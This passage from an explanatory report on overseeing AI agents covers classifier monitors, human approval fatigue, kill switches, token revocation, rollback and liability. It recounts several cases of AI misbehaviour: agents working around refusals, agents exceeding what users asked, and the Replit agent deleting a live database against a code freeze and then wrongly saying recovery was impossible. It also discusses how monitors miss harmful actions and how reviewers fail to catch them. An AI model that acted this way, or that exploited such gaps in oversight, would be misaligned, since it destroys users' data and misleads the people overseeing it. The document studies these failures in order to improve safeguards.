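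Most actions bypass this classifier. The agent can read and search files freely, and it can edit files inside the current project because the developer can review those edits later. The classifier checks riskier actions, such as running commands, contacting websites and creating sub-agents. It checks a task when the agent delegates it, because a sub-agent treats its parent's instruction as the user's request, so everything the sub-agent does may look authorised.

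The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons about the same information before making the final decision. Anthropic published error rates for both arrangements.

| | Harmless actions blocked, in 10,000 real actions | Harmful actions missed, in 52 real cases of agents overstepping | Harmful actions missed, in 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data |
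|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes auto mode much less annoying by reducing false alarms from about one harmless action in 12 to one in 250, but it also lets more harmful actions through. The 17% figure is the most relevant to ordinary use, though it comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

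In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but was wrong about what the user had agreed to. The supply agent's monitor would have the same difficulty determining whether the manager's request to keep the supplier records up to date authorised the agent to change a bank account.

When the classifier blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and tells it to find a safer method. The agent may instead look for a way around the refusal, so Claude Code counts refusals and hands control to a person after three in a row or 20 in a session. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that did more than they had asked while staying inside the permitted workspace.

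Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports outside tests as well. The safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work, and changes to the classifier reduced its miss rate from 12% to 7%. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts to hijack Anthropic's models through prompt injection, and none succeeded in auto mode. This second result is weak evidence of the classifier's effectiveness, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with permission checks switched off.

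### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents that each take 200 consequential actions a day, and 20 of those 200,000 actions are harmful. Reviewing every action for 30 seconds would take about 1,667 hours a day, or more than 200 people working eight-hour shifts.

The company instead installs a monitor that flags 80% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. It raises about 2,016 alerts, of which 16 are real and 2,000 are false. People can review these in about 17 hours. If they recognise 70% of the real ones, the number of harmful actions stopped is

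20 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 11.

The other nine go ahead. The monitor misses four of them, and reviewers approve about five.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Alerts a day | Review time | Harmful actions stopped | Harmful actions that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,016 | 17 hours | 11 | 9 |
| Monitor flags 95% of harmful actions | 2,019 | 17 hours | 13 | 7 |
| Monitor flags 0.1% of harmless actions | 216 | 2 hours | 11 | 9 |
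| Monitor flags 5% of harmless actions | 10,015 | 83 hours | 11 | 9 |
| Reviewers recognise 30% of real alerts | 2,016 | 17 hours | 5 | 15 |
| Reviewers spend five minutes on each alert | 2,016 | 168 hours | 11 | 9 |
| 200 actions are harmful | 2,158 | 18 hours | 112 | 88 |
| The company runs 10,000 agents | 20,160 | 168 hours | 112 | 88 |

False alarms account for nearly all of the work. Only one alert in 126 is real, so a reviewer who handles 120 an hour will see a harmful action about once an hour. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% doesn't stop any more harm in the table, because the share of real alerts that reviewers recognise is held fixed there. In practice they would probably recognise more, since they could spend almost five minutes on each alert in the original 17 hours.

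Perfect reviewers would stop only 16 of the 20 harmful actions, because the other four never reach them. The company could also let the monitor block actions without asking anyone. With the error rates of Anthropic's two-stage classifier, it would stop about 17 harmful actions and block 800 harmless ones. There would probably be more false alarms in practice, because Anthropic measured its 0.4% false alarm rate on all kinds of actions, many of them trivial, while every action in this example is consequential.

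### How well people supervise

Psychologists have long doubted that people make good supervisors of machines. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) observed that automation does routine work and leaves people to watch for rare failures, which they do badly over long periods. People also lose the practice they need to take over when something goes wrong.

Ben Green reached a similar conclusion about governments in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and argued that people cannot provide the oversight the policies call for. The policies can then make a faulty system look acceptable because a person is nominally checking it. The EU's AI Act also relies on human oversight. In *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt consider this approach ill-suited to agents.

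In the largest recent experiment on people approving agents' actions, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code without telling them what it was measuring. During each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

The testers caught only six commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. The testers also became less careful during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

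However, the testers worked in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose. A developer protecting a customer database might be more careful. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and developers get more use out of an agent that doesn't keep stopping. The experiment is good evidence that people miss dangerous requests in a stream of routine ones, but weaker evidence of how often this happens at work.

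Users approved 93% of permission requests according to Anthropic's earlier article, and 97% according to its August one. These rates do not prove that users were careless, but 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about commands, which suggests that many found the requests a nuisance.

Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded them for harm that users had not explicitly asked for, and found serious cases, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, so those who used auto mode may have been doing different work.

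Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August. By 12 November, interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Many developers who once approved commands one by one now leave most of those decisions to a classifier unless they change the setting.

People also miss errors when they have time to inspect finished work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete six programming tasks each with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't detect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%).

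Participants rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of the cases where they missed the defect. Time spent was a better indicator of success than confidence. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but people who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did.

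A visible failure made participants more alert, but apparently not for long. When a task with a hidden defect came straight after one with an obvious failure, they fixed 12 of 24 defects. When a correct task came between the two, they fixed 1 of 11. The samples are small and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty.

Dissanayake's participants relied on passing checks much as professionals do. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found developers treating test results as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct.

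In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) compared earlier and later reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked agent-written code on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review software. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Reviewers also wrote an average of 22% fewer comments on individual lines of code in their last tenth of reviews than in their first.

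The reviewers may have become careless, or the agents may have improved. Yu and colleagues favour the first explanation, habituation, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. But better code would also need fewer comments, and the study did not measure code quality directly. Approval rates for human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, which rules out a general lowering of standards but is consistent with both explanations.

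Better displays may not make people more accurate at checking an agent's work. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies with 12 people each, using an agent that browses the web. With a display they designed to show the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster, but their overall accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

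Some approval requests give people almost no information to judge them by. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but the script can contain any instructions.

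NIST warns that relying heavily on human approval creates a severe risk of "consent fatigue". It compares this to an attack in which criminals send someone repeated login requests until the person approves one to make the requests stop. An agent that asks too often can train its user to click "allow" without considering the request. The log will then contain a person's approval for every action, but those approvals will be poor evidence of who was responsible because nobody made a considered decision.

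These studies measure different things, so they don't give a single rate for human reviewers. But the 70% used in the calculation above looks optimistic for people who approve requests quickly. At the 13.6% rate in Anthropic's experiment, reviewers would stop about two of the 20 harmful actions.

### Using people's attention better

The manager can reduce approval requests by approving a plan before the agent starts. The supply agent might propose to update the telephone numbers of 12 suppliers and leave all bank details unchanged. Anthropic's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, so they seem to give plans more thought. They probably reject some plans because they prefer another approach, rather than because they noticed a danger. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as a possible remedy for consent fatigue.

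A plan offers little protection unless software enforces it, and no plan can cover every situation. When the forged e-mail arrives, the agent has to return to the manager with a change to the plan, and she has to notice why the change matters.

General rules are another way to decide in advance, but they did badly in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Yan asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some approved actions one by one, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some wrote rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, setting each to "allow", "ask" or "never".

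People who wrote rules blocked a smaller share of the overreach, 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved each action and 14.5 points less than with the automated reviewer. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions, and they then approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing them. The three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show that rules themselves made people less careful, but it does suggest that rules help little if people won't choose "never".

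A firm could instead require approval only for rare actions that could do serious damage. The supply agent could correct a telephone number by itself but would always need approval to change a bank account. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that approval requests should show whether the user can undo the action. Deleting a file that has a backup is much less serious than deleting the only copy.

It is hard to decide what belongs on the list because steps that are harmless individually can cause harm together. For example, an agent might copy a confidential price list into a shared folder and later make the folder public. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes an approval screen that links a request to the agent's earlier actions and shows their combined consequences. This would give the manager a reason to refuse the second step, but she would have more to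 read.

Sampling takes less work than reviewing everything, but it rarely stops harm. If the company with 1,000 agents checked a random 1% of their actions, reviewers would see 2,000 a day and find a harmful one about every five days. Sampling is more useful for finding common problems, such as an agent that regularly picks the wrong delivery date.

It's also a slow way to measure what the monitor misses. In the example, the monitor passes about 198,000 actions a day without an alert, and only four of them are harmful. The company would learn more by inserting fake harmful actions that cannot take effect, much as Anthropic did in its experiment. If reviewers approve most of the fakes, the company knows its approval step isn't working.

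Such tests might also keep reviewers alert. Dissanayake's participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first half of the study and 51% in the second, after seeing the results of their earlier work. Practice may explain part of the improvement. The researchers found no sign that participants got better at judging when to be confident.

Reviewers also need enough time and information to reach their own view. The office manager can't detect a good forgery by looking at it for 30 seconds. She has to call the cleaning company, which might take ten minutes. She has time for this if the firm changes a supplier's bank details twice a month, but not if she receives 50 alerts a day.

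The reviewer must also be free to refuse approval. If her boss blames her for every late payment but never asks about the changes she approved, she has good reason to approve them. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described skipping review under time pressure. Yu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, rotating reviewers, checking long runs of approvals a second time, and showing reviewers how often work they approved later proved faulty.

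The best arrangement for the supply agent is probably to monitor everything automatically and require human approval for the few changes that are costly and hard to reverse. Anthropic similarly recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, despite its classifier's results.

### Model deployment cards

A firm's log covers only its own agents, so outsiders would need figures from the company that runs a model to find out how it behaves across thousands of firms. Developers already publish model cards, which mostly report pre-release tests. Hadfield and colleagues propose adding model deployment cards, which would regularly report what models do once people are using them.

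Each card would have two sets of figures. The external set would cover use by customers and might include cases of misuse, attempts to get around a model's safeguards, incidents reported to the police, and how often agents cheat or exaggerate what they have done. The internal set would cover the company's own use and might include attempts by agents to escape their restrictions, signs of agents colluding, and the number of employees with access to the model itself.

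Companies could publish a card after each financial quarter and give some details only to auditors or regulators. Hadfield and colleagues expect the burden to be modest because developers already have most of the data. They hope one company will start voluntarily and others will feel pressure to follow, although legislation might eventually require the cards.

The figures would be hard to compare. In the example, the company would report stopping 11 harmful actions, and the nine that got through would appear only if someone discovered them later. If it improved its monitor to flag 95% of harmful actions, the reported number would rise to 13 and the company might look less safe. A card would be more informative if it also gave the total number of actions and the share of deliberately inserted test cases that the monitor and reviewers caught.

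A developer also can't report harm it never hears about. If the office manager had approved the forged bank details, the firm might not have discovered the loss until the cleaning company complained about an unpaid bill. Even then, the proposal would not require the firm to tell the developer.

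## Stopping agents and undoing their actions

Even with a good monitor and attentive reviewers, some harmful actions will go ahead, so a firm also needs a way to stop an agent and repair the damage. Suppose a firm asks its supply agent to remove duplicates from 20,000 old supplier records. The agent starts merging the records of different companies with similar names, at five merges a second.

### The steps of a stop

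Stopping the agent takes several steps, and most of the delay may come after someone has decided to act. The times below are illustrative.

| Step | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | A monitor picks up an unusual number of merges and alerts the manager on duty | 60 seconds |
| Decide | The manager reads the alert and orders a stop | 30 seconds |
| Revoke | The authorisation server stops issuing tokens to the agent | Almost none |
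| Let the revocation take effect | The purchasing system keeps accepting the agent's last token until it expires | Up to 15 minutes |
| Deal with actions under way | Staff look for half-finished merges, scheduled payments and tasks that sub-agents have already received | Minutes to days |
| Restore | Staff repair the records, and restart the agent once they understand the cause | Hours to days |

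Revocation means withdrawing an agent's credentials or permissions so that services refuse its further actions. If the revocation time runs from the manager's order until the purchasing system refuses the agent's requests, then

actions before the stop ≤ action rate × (detection time + decision time + revocation time).

With tokens that last 15 minutes, the limit is 5 × (60 + 30 + 900) = 4,950 merges. With tokens that last 60 seconds, it is 5 × (60 + 30 + 60) = 750.

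These are worst cases, because the agent's last token will usually be partway through its life when the manager orders the stop. If a 15-minute token has half its life left, the agent makes 2,700 merges.

Once tokens are short-lived, shortening them further helps no more than speeding up the other steps by the same amount. Cutting the token's life from 60 seconds to 30 prevents 150 merges, and so does detecting the problem 30 seconds sooner. The purchasing system could instead check before every merge whether the agent still has permission. This would reduce the total number of merges to about 450, but it would add the same delays and outage risk as a policy engine.

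Slowing the agent down can be just as effective. At one merge every two seconds, it would make at most 495 merges even with 15-minute tokens. But 20,000 actions would then take about 11 hours instead of just over one.

The action rate has to include every copy of the agent and all its sub-agents. Ten copies making the same mistake could complete 49,500 merges before a stop took effect. If sub-agents hold their own tokens and nobody revokes them, the formula gives no limit.

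### Where the stop belongs and who may use it

The simplest way to stop an agent is to send it a message, but this works only if the agent reads, understands and obeys the message. An agent in the middle of a long task may not see the message until it has finished, and one compromised by prompt injection may ignore it. DeBardeleben argues that the process that proposes an action should not be the only one to approve and audit it. By the same reasoning, stopping an agent should not depend only on the agent itself.

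To stop an agent, a firm has to both shut down its program and revoke the tokens that it and its sub-agents use, through controls the agent can't reach. If the firm only shuts down the program, sub-agents may carry on with their own tokens. If it only revokes the tokens, the program keeps running and may find other credentials, as OpenAI's agents did during the Hugging Face breach.

Whoever first sees a problem should probably be able to stop a single agent without asking a director. If the agent is tidying supplier records, a mistaken stop might delay the work by an afternoon, while a late one could let the agent damage thousands of records. Restarting the agent should require more care, because the fault may still be there.

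A switch that stops every agent in a large company is more dangerous than one that stops a single agent, since an attacker could use it to shut down the business. The company might require two people to operate it. The developer also needs a way to stop a faulty product for all its customers at once, and a supplier must be able to refuse one agent's orders without waiting for the agent's owner to respond.

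Stopping an agent can cause damage. If the supply agent is stopped after it pays a deposit but before it confirms the order, the firm may lose both the money and the goods. The agent can't finish or cancel the purchase because its permissions have been revoked. A person or a separate recovery program has to take over, using a log of the agent's actions.

It is also hard to stop only the activity that caused the problem. DeBardeleben recounts that the US government barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after their release in June. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it briefly suspended both models for everyone. A firm can limit such disruption by preparing partial stops, such as one that lets an agent read records but not change them.

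### Knight Capital

Stock markets needed ways to stop fast software long before AI agents existed. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost control of a program that sent customers' orders to exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains how this happened.

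In late July, Knight installed new code on seven of the program's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function was meant to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares for a customer, but a change in 2005 had disabled this check, and Knight had not retested the function. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on the old function.

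When the market opened at 9.30 a.m., the eighth server began sending orders without stopping. In about 45 minutes, while handling 212 customer orders, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 a second. It was left with unwanted positions worth billions of dollars and lost over $460 million on them, an average of about $10 million for each minute of delay.

Knight had several chances to detect the fault. From about 8 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned an error in the order program, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read such messages. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the program sending the orders. Knight's main risk monitor showed positions only after trades went through, raised no automatic alarms,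 and gave delayed and inaccurate figures when trading was heavy.

Knight also had no procedure for handling such an emergency. Its engineers looked for the cause while the program continued to trade. In one attempt at a fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. According to the SEC, this activated the old function on those servers too and made the problem worse.

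The exchanges had stronger protections. After the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when many share prices briefly collapsed, they had adopted circuit breakers, which automatically halt trading in a stock after a sharp price movement. Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chair, said these breakers had helped limit the effects of Knight's failure (quoted in CMS, 2012). They protected the market more than they protected Knight, which could keep losing money on any stock whose price didn't move sharply enough to trigger a halt.

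Exchanges can also cancel trades. After the flash crash, they cancelled trades priced at least 60% away from the earlier level, according to an SEC order in the Federal Register (2010). In 2012, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks. Knight wanted more cancellations, but the SEC held to the rules, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Better Markets' *Please Tell the Regulators That There Was A Wall St Created Financial Crash* (2012). This was fair to the people who had traded with Knight, some of whom may already have resold the shares, but Knight had to raise $400 million from investors within days to stay in business (Knight Capital Group, 2012).

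A rule the SEC adopted in 2010 already required brokers to prevent such failures. A broker must block erroneous orders, and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, before they reach the market. Its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. In October 2013, Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule. In its earlier reviews, Knight had mostly listed its controls and checked that they worked as intended. It did not sufficiently consider what would happen if the order program itself malfunctioned.

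A firm could apply much of this directly to the supply agent.

| What Knight lacked | What the firm could do |
|---|---|
| A check comparing orders sent with orders received | Compare the agent's merges with an independent list of likely duplicates |
| A company-wide limit that automatically blocked further orders | Make the purchasing system refuse changes after 200 merges until a person approves more |
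| A second person to check the new code on every server | Confirm that every copy of the agent runs the approved version |
| An emergency procedure | Tell staff to stop the agent first and look for the cause afterwards |

The limit of 200 merges is especially useful because it works even if nobody notices a problem. It reduces the worst case from 4,950 merges to 200, however long the token remains valid.

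Knight Capital's trading failure is a good precedent for errors that repeat at high speed, but it is less informative about agents that adapt. Knight's program kept sending the same kind of order and didn't try another route when blocked. Its trades also all went through exchanges with common rules for halting and cancelling them, whereas an agent may deal with forty suppliers that have no such rules.

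### Two kinds of rollback

One kind of rollback restores a saved state. If the firm copied its supplier records before the agent started, it can replace the damaged records with the copy. Chan and colleagues cite a system by Patil and others that runs actions chosen by language models and can return to an earlier saved state.

Restoring a backup is simple, but it erases legitimate changes that people have made since. If a colleague corrected a telephone number while the agent was merging records, she has to correct it again. The firm can also restore only its own systems. If the agent has ordered paper from a supplier, restoring the backup removes the firm's record of the order but does not cancel the order.

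For that order, the firm needs a compensating action, a new action that offsets the first. Computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem worked out the idea for databases in *Sagas* (1987). They were concerned with transactions that ran for hours and locked data that other users needed. They proposed splitting each one into a series of shorter transactions, called a saga, and writing a compensating transaction for each step that might need to be undone.

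Suppose the supply agent has to reserve a printer, pay a deposit and book an engineer to install it. Call these steps T₁, T₂ and T₃, and the actions that compensate for the first two C₁ and C₂. If no engineer is available, T₃ fails, and the system runs

T₁, T₂, C₂, C₁.

It gets the deposit refunded and then releases the printer. The saga ends with either all three steps complete or compensation for every step that went through.

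Compensation doesn't put the world back exactly as it was. The supplier may keep a cancellation fee, and another customer may have bought a different printer because this one was reserved. Other people can see and act on each step of a saga before the saga finishes. Garcia-Molina and Salem accepted this to avoid locking the data.

A compensating action can also fail, for example if the supplier refuses the refund or goes out of business. The firm therefore has to decide in advance who will deal with failed compensations, particularly if it has already revoked the agent's access.

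### Which actions the firm can undo

| Type | Examples | How to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Merging records that have a backup; moving a file | Restore the earlier state |
| Compensable | Ordering paper; paying a supplier; booking a delivery | Cancel, refund or correct, and accept some remaining cost |
| Irreversible | Sending a confidential price list to a competitor; deleting the only copy of a file; injuring someone with a robot | Prevent the action, or pay for the harm |

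Actions can move down this table as time passes. The firm may be able to cancel an order free of charge until the supplier dispatches it. A bank has a better chance of recovering a payment before the recipient withdraws the money. A monitor that takes a day to detect a problem may therefore leave the firm with far fewer options than one that takes a minute.

The number of actions also matters, because a reversal that is easy once may be impractical several thousand times. If staff need five minutes to check each bad merge by hand, repairing 4,950 of them would take over 400 hours, compared with about 63 hours for 750. About 40 of 4,950 actions would be irreversible at the 0.8% rate in Anthropic's February study.

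Firms can make some actions easier to undo by delaying them. If a firm held its agent's outgoing e-mails for 20 minutes and took 16 and a half minutes to stop the agent, it could still delete every e-mail from that period. The delay would be a nuisance in a live negotiation but would hardly matter for a routine request for quotes.

DeBardeleben argues that how much authority an agent gets should depend on how hard an action is to undo, the possible harm, the uncertainty about the action, and the chance that the organisation will notice a failure. This is a better basis for setting limits than reversibility alone, because an agent that changes delivery dates without anyone noticing may do more damage than one that makes a single obvious and permanent mistake.

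### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's AI agent. According to his public account, the agent deleted the application's live database during a code freeze, after he had told it to make no changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 company executives.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback could not recover the data. He tried one anyway, and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have spent weeks rebuilding a database that he could have restored in a few minutes.

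The freeze was only an instruction to the agent, which still had permission to change the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones. He also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it alter their code. Separating the databases does more to prevent a repeat, because it removes the agent's access to the live database instead of relying on it to follow instructions.

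Much of the detail comes from one user's posts, so the case is weak evidence of how often agents delete databases. But it shows why people need to know how to restore their data without asking the agent, and why they should practise beforehand.

### Moral hazard

Easy rollbacks could make people careless, a problem economists call moral hazard. Chan and colleagues point out that developers would have less reason to build good oversight layers, and users less reason to watch their agents, if someone else would always undo the damage. Whoever runs the rollback system would bear the cost.

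Chan and colleagues suggest dealing with this problem as insurers do, by making users pay a premium, a deductible (the first part of any loss) or a share of each claim. Suppose the firm had to pay £10 for every order it asked suppliers to reverse. Reversing 4,950 orders would cost it £49,500, so it would have a strong reason to limit how fast its agent could place orders.

That charge falls on the firm, which may have no way to improve the agent. An insurer could influence the developer by charging lower premiums for products with better records. Chan and colleagues also ask whether access to rollbacks should depend on an agent's reliability. This might encourage improvements, but it could deny rollbacks to customers of the least reliable agents, who are most likely to need them.

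Sellers have their own objection, since an online shop can't plan its stock if customers' agents keep reversing their orders. Chan and colleagues think governments could intervene where the benefits of rollbacks outweigh these drawbacks, and note that US law already lets consumers dispute fraudulent card payments. Buyers and sellers could also agree beforehand to allow reversals only under narrow conditions, such as when an independent monitor finds that one party's agent manipulated the other's.

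### Whether kill switches and rollbacks can work for agents

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that emergency kill switches or rollbacks will be reliable. A kill switch shuts down a system when certain events occur, so someone has to specify those events in advance, which is often impossible for an agent working in new situations. A rollback needs a clearly defined safe state to return to, and there may not be one after an agent has taken consequential, irreversible actions.

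Gardhouse and colleagues direct this criticism at the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to let people interrupt them with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. They think this is naive, because people may not be able to understand what an agent is doing in real time, and halting it or reversing its actions may not be technically feasible. They also find that, while providers must design oversight measures and deployers must assign competent people with the authority to intervene, the Act doesn't clearly require deployers to put complex oversight measures into practice. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists loss of control as a risk but doesn't discuss model-level emergency stops.

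The argument about kill switches is only partly convincing. A trigger doesn't have to describe the particular fault. Nobody at Knight could have been expected to foresee the exact combination of an old function and a missed server, but an automatic limit on the firm's total position would have stopped the trading. Limits on spending, the number of changes or repeated refusals can work the same way for agents. A person can also stop an agent for a reason nobody wrote down beforehand.

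General limits don't help with harmful actions that look normal. An agent that sends one confidential document to the wrong person won't exceed any limit on volume, and a single e-mail leaves no time to intervene. For such actions, the firm has to rely on permissions and prior approval.

The argument about rollbacks is stronger. Knight's engineers returned seven servers to an earlier version that they had reason to think was safe, but it contained the same fault as the eighth server. An agent's earlier state may likewise include the malicious text that misled it, so restoring that state could restart the problem. A firm can reduce this risk by testing a saved state in isolation before using it, but that takes time and won't retrieve a leaked document.

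### Agents on private hardware

When an agent runs on a developer's or cloud company's servers, that company can switch it off. If someone runs a downloaded open model on a home computer, no provider can revoke access to the model, but others can still cut off some of the things the agent needs.

If an agent runs on rented machines, or tries to rent more, the computing provider can close the customer's account. This works only if the provider can tell which customer is responsible, and it doesn't affect a computer that the operator owns. The operator may also keep copies of the agent with several providers.

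Banks and payment companies can freeze an agent's money. Hadfield and colleagues suggest limiting the kinds of transactions agents may make and setting up procedures to freeze accounts known to be associated with rogue agents. A freeze can prevent an agent from paying for computers or services, though it doesn't stop the program itself. It can also hurt an innocent account holder, so the procedure would need a quick appeal.

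Agents could use cryptocurrency to get around these measures. Hadfield and colleagues warn that it has no identity layer, little oversight and no way to reverse transactions, and that very strict rules on ordinary payments could push agents towards it. They propose that developers train agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a person explicitly authorises it. This could reduce accidental use, but someone running an open model could train the refusal away.

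Counterparties can also refuse to deal with the agent. This works best when many of them recognise the agent, which is difficult if it has no ID or keeps changing its name. Together, these measures may isolate an agent without switching it off. Chan and colleagues leave open which organisation should respond when an agent running on private hardware causes an incident.

### Incident reporting

A counterparty may be the first to learn that an agent needs stopping. Chan and colleagues give the example of one agent passing malicious code or instructions to another. The company that deployed the first agent would not see what happened to the second. If the first agent runs on private hardware where nobody can monitor it, a report from its victim may be the only warning.

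Chan and colleagues define an incident as an event that could result in harm, so people could report near misses as well as losses. They would let agents file reports too. If the supply agent receives a quotation containing hidden instructions, it could send the text, the time and the sender's agent ID to a reporting service, even if it did not follow the instructions. It could file thousands of these reports a day, which could reveal more incidents but also overwhelm the service.

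It is less clear who should receive these reports. The deployer can stop its own agent fastest, the developer can fix a fault that affects many customers, and a regulator can look for patterns across companies. A shared service could pass each report to all the organisations that need it. Some AI companies already pay people to report security flaws, and civil-society groups collect a wider range of incidents, but when Chan and colleagues surveyed these schemes in 2025, none committed governments or companies to respond. OpenAI sent its warning about the Medicare portal to an address for public tip-offs, which a reporting service with known contacts might have prevented.

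False reports are a serious problem because agents can easily write convincing ones. A company could use them to damage a competitor, and an attacker could flood a regulator with them to distract it from a real incident. Chan and colleagues suggest linking each report to a legal person, or asking for a credential that proves a real person is behind it. The service could also prioritise reports that come with logs, or similar reports from unconnected organisations. It shouldn't reject anonymous reports outright, since an employee who reports her own company may have good reason to hide her name.

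Companies may stay silent to protect their reputations, and Chan and colleagues point to confidential reporting in aviation as a possible remedy. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System takes reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others about mistakes and near misses. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a scheme in 1975, but people were reluctant to confess to an agency that could fine pilots or suspend their licences. NASA, which has no such power, took over the reports in 1976. Its staff remove names before sharing a report. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days, unless they involve an accident or a crime.

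An AI reporting scheme could copy the aviation system by separating the body that receives reports from the body that punishes. It would have to protect companies and their staff rather than agents, because an agent has no licence to lose. As in aviation, voluntary reports would show what kinds of things go wrong but not how often.

Confidential reporting is more appropriate for near misses than for incidents that cause harm. If an agent has broken into a computer system, its owner needs to know quickly, even if this hurts the developer's reputation. Chan and colleagues expect that holding companies accountable for incidents will probably require government intervention. A sensible policy would keep reports of near misses confidential but require companies to notify the victims whenever an agent has caused damage or gained access without permission.

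## Legal responsibility for what agents do

When nobody can reverse what an agent has done, someone has to bear the loss. Suppose the office manager asks the supply agent, which may spend up to £1,000 on an order, to restock the cleaning cupboard. The agent uses another company's catalogue tool, which lists floor cleaner in "units", and assumes that a unit is a one-litre bottle when it is a 25-litre drum. It orders 40 units for £900 and picks overnight delivery without a signature because that is £15 cheaper. The driver leaves the drums in a yard that the firm shares with a bookshop, and one leaks into the bookshop's storeroom and ruins £20,000 worth of books.

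The agent stayed within its permissions. The supplier wants its £900, the firm wants to return the drums, and the bookshop wants to know whom to sue.

### Who pays for the floor cleaner

The supplier has the easiest claim. Courts in England and the United States generally ask whether a reasonable person would have thought the other side was agreeing, whatever it privately intended, so the firm cannot defend itself by showing that nobody there wanted 40 drums. The supplier still has to prove that the order came from the firm and accepted the terms on offer.

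Agency law leads to much the same result. A human purchasing clerk can bind her employer if she has actual authority, or if the employer's conduct leads the supplier to reasonably believe she has it. Software can't be an agent in this legal sense. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so an order placed by a firm's software counts as the firm's own.

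US lawmakers dealt with contracts made by software long before language models. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which every state except New York has adopted, uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that starts or responds to a transaction without a person reviewing it. Two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or the resulting terms. The federal E-SIGN Act (2000) also recognises these contracts if the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. Attribution is easy to show for the floor cleaner, because the firm gave the agent its purchasing account. It would be harder if a malicious web page had directed the agent.

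The firm might escape the contract if the supplier knew the order was a mistake. But an order for forty drums, though odd for a small office, is not obviously impossible, and the supplier's software may have accepted it without anyone seeing it.

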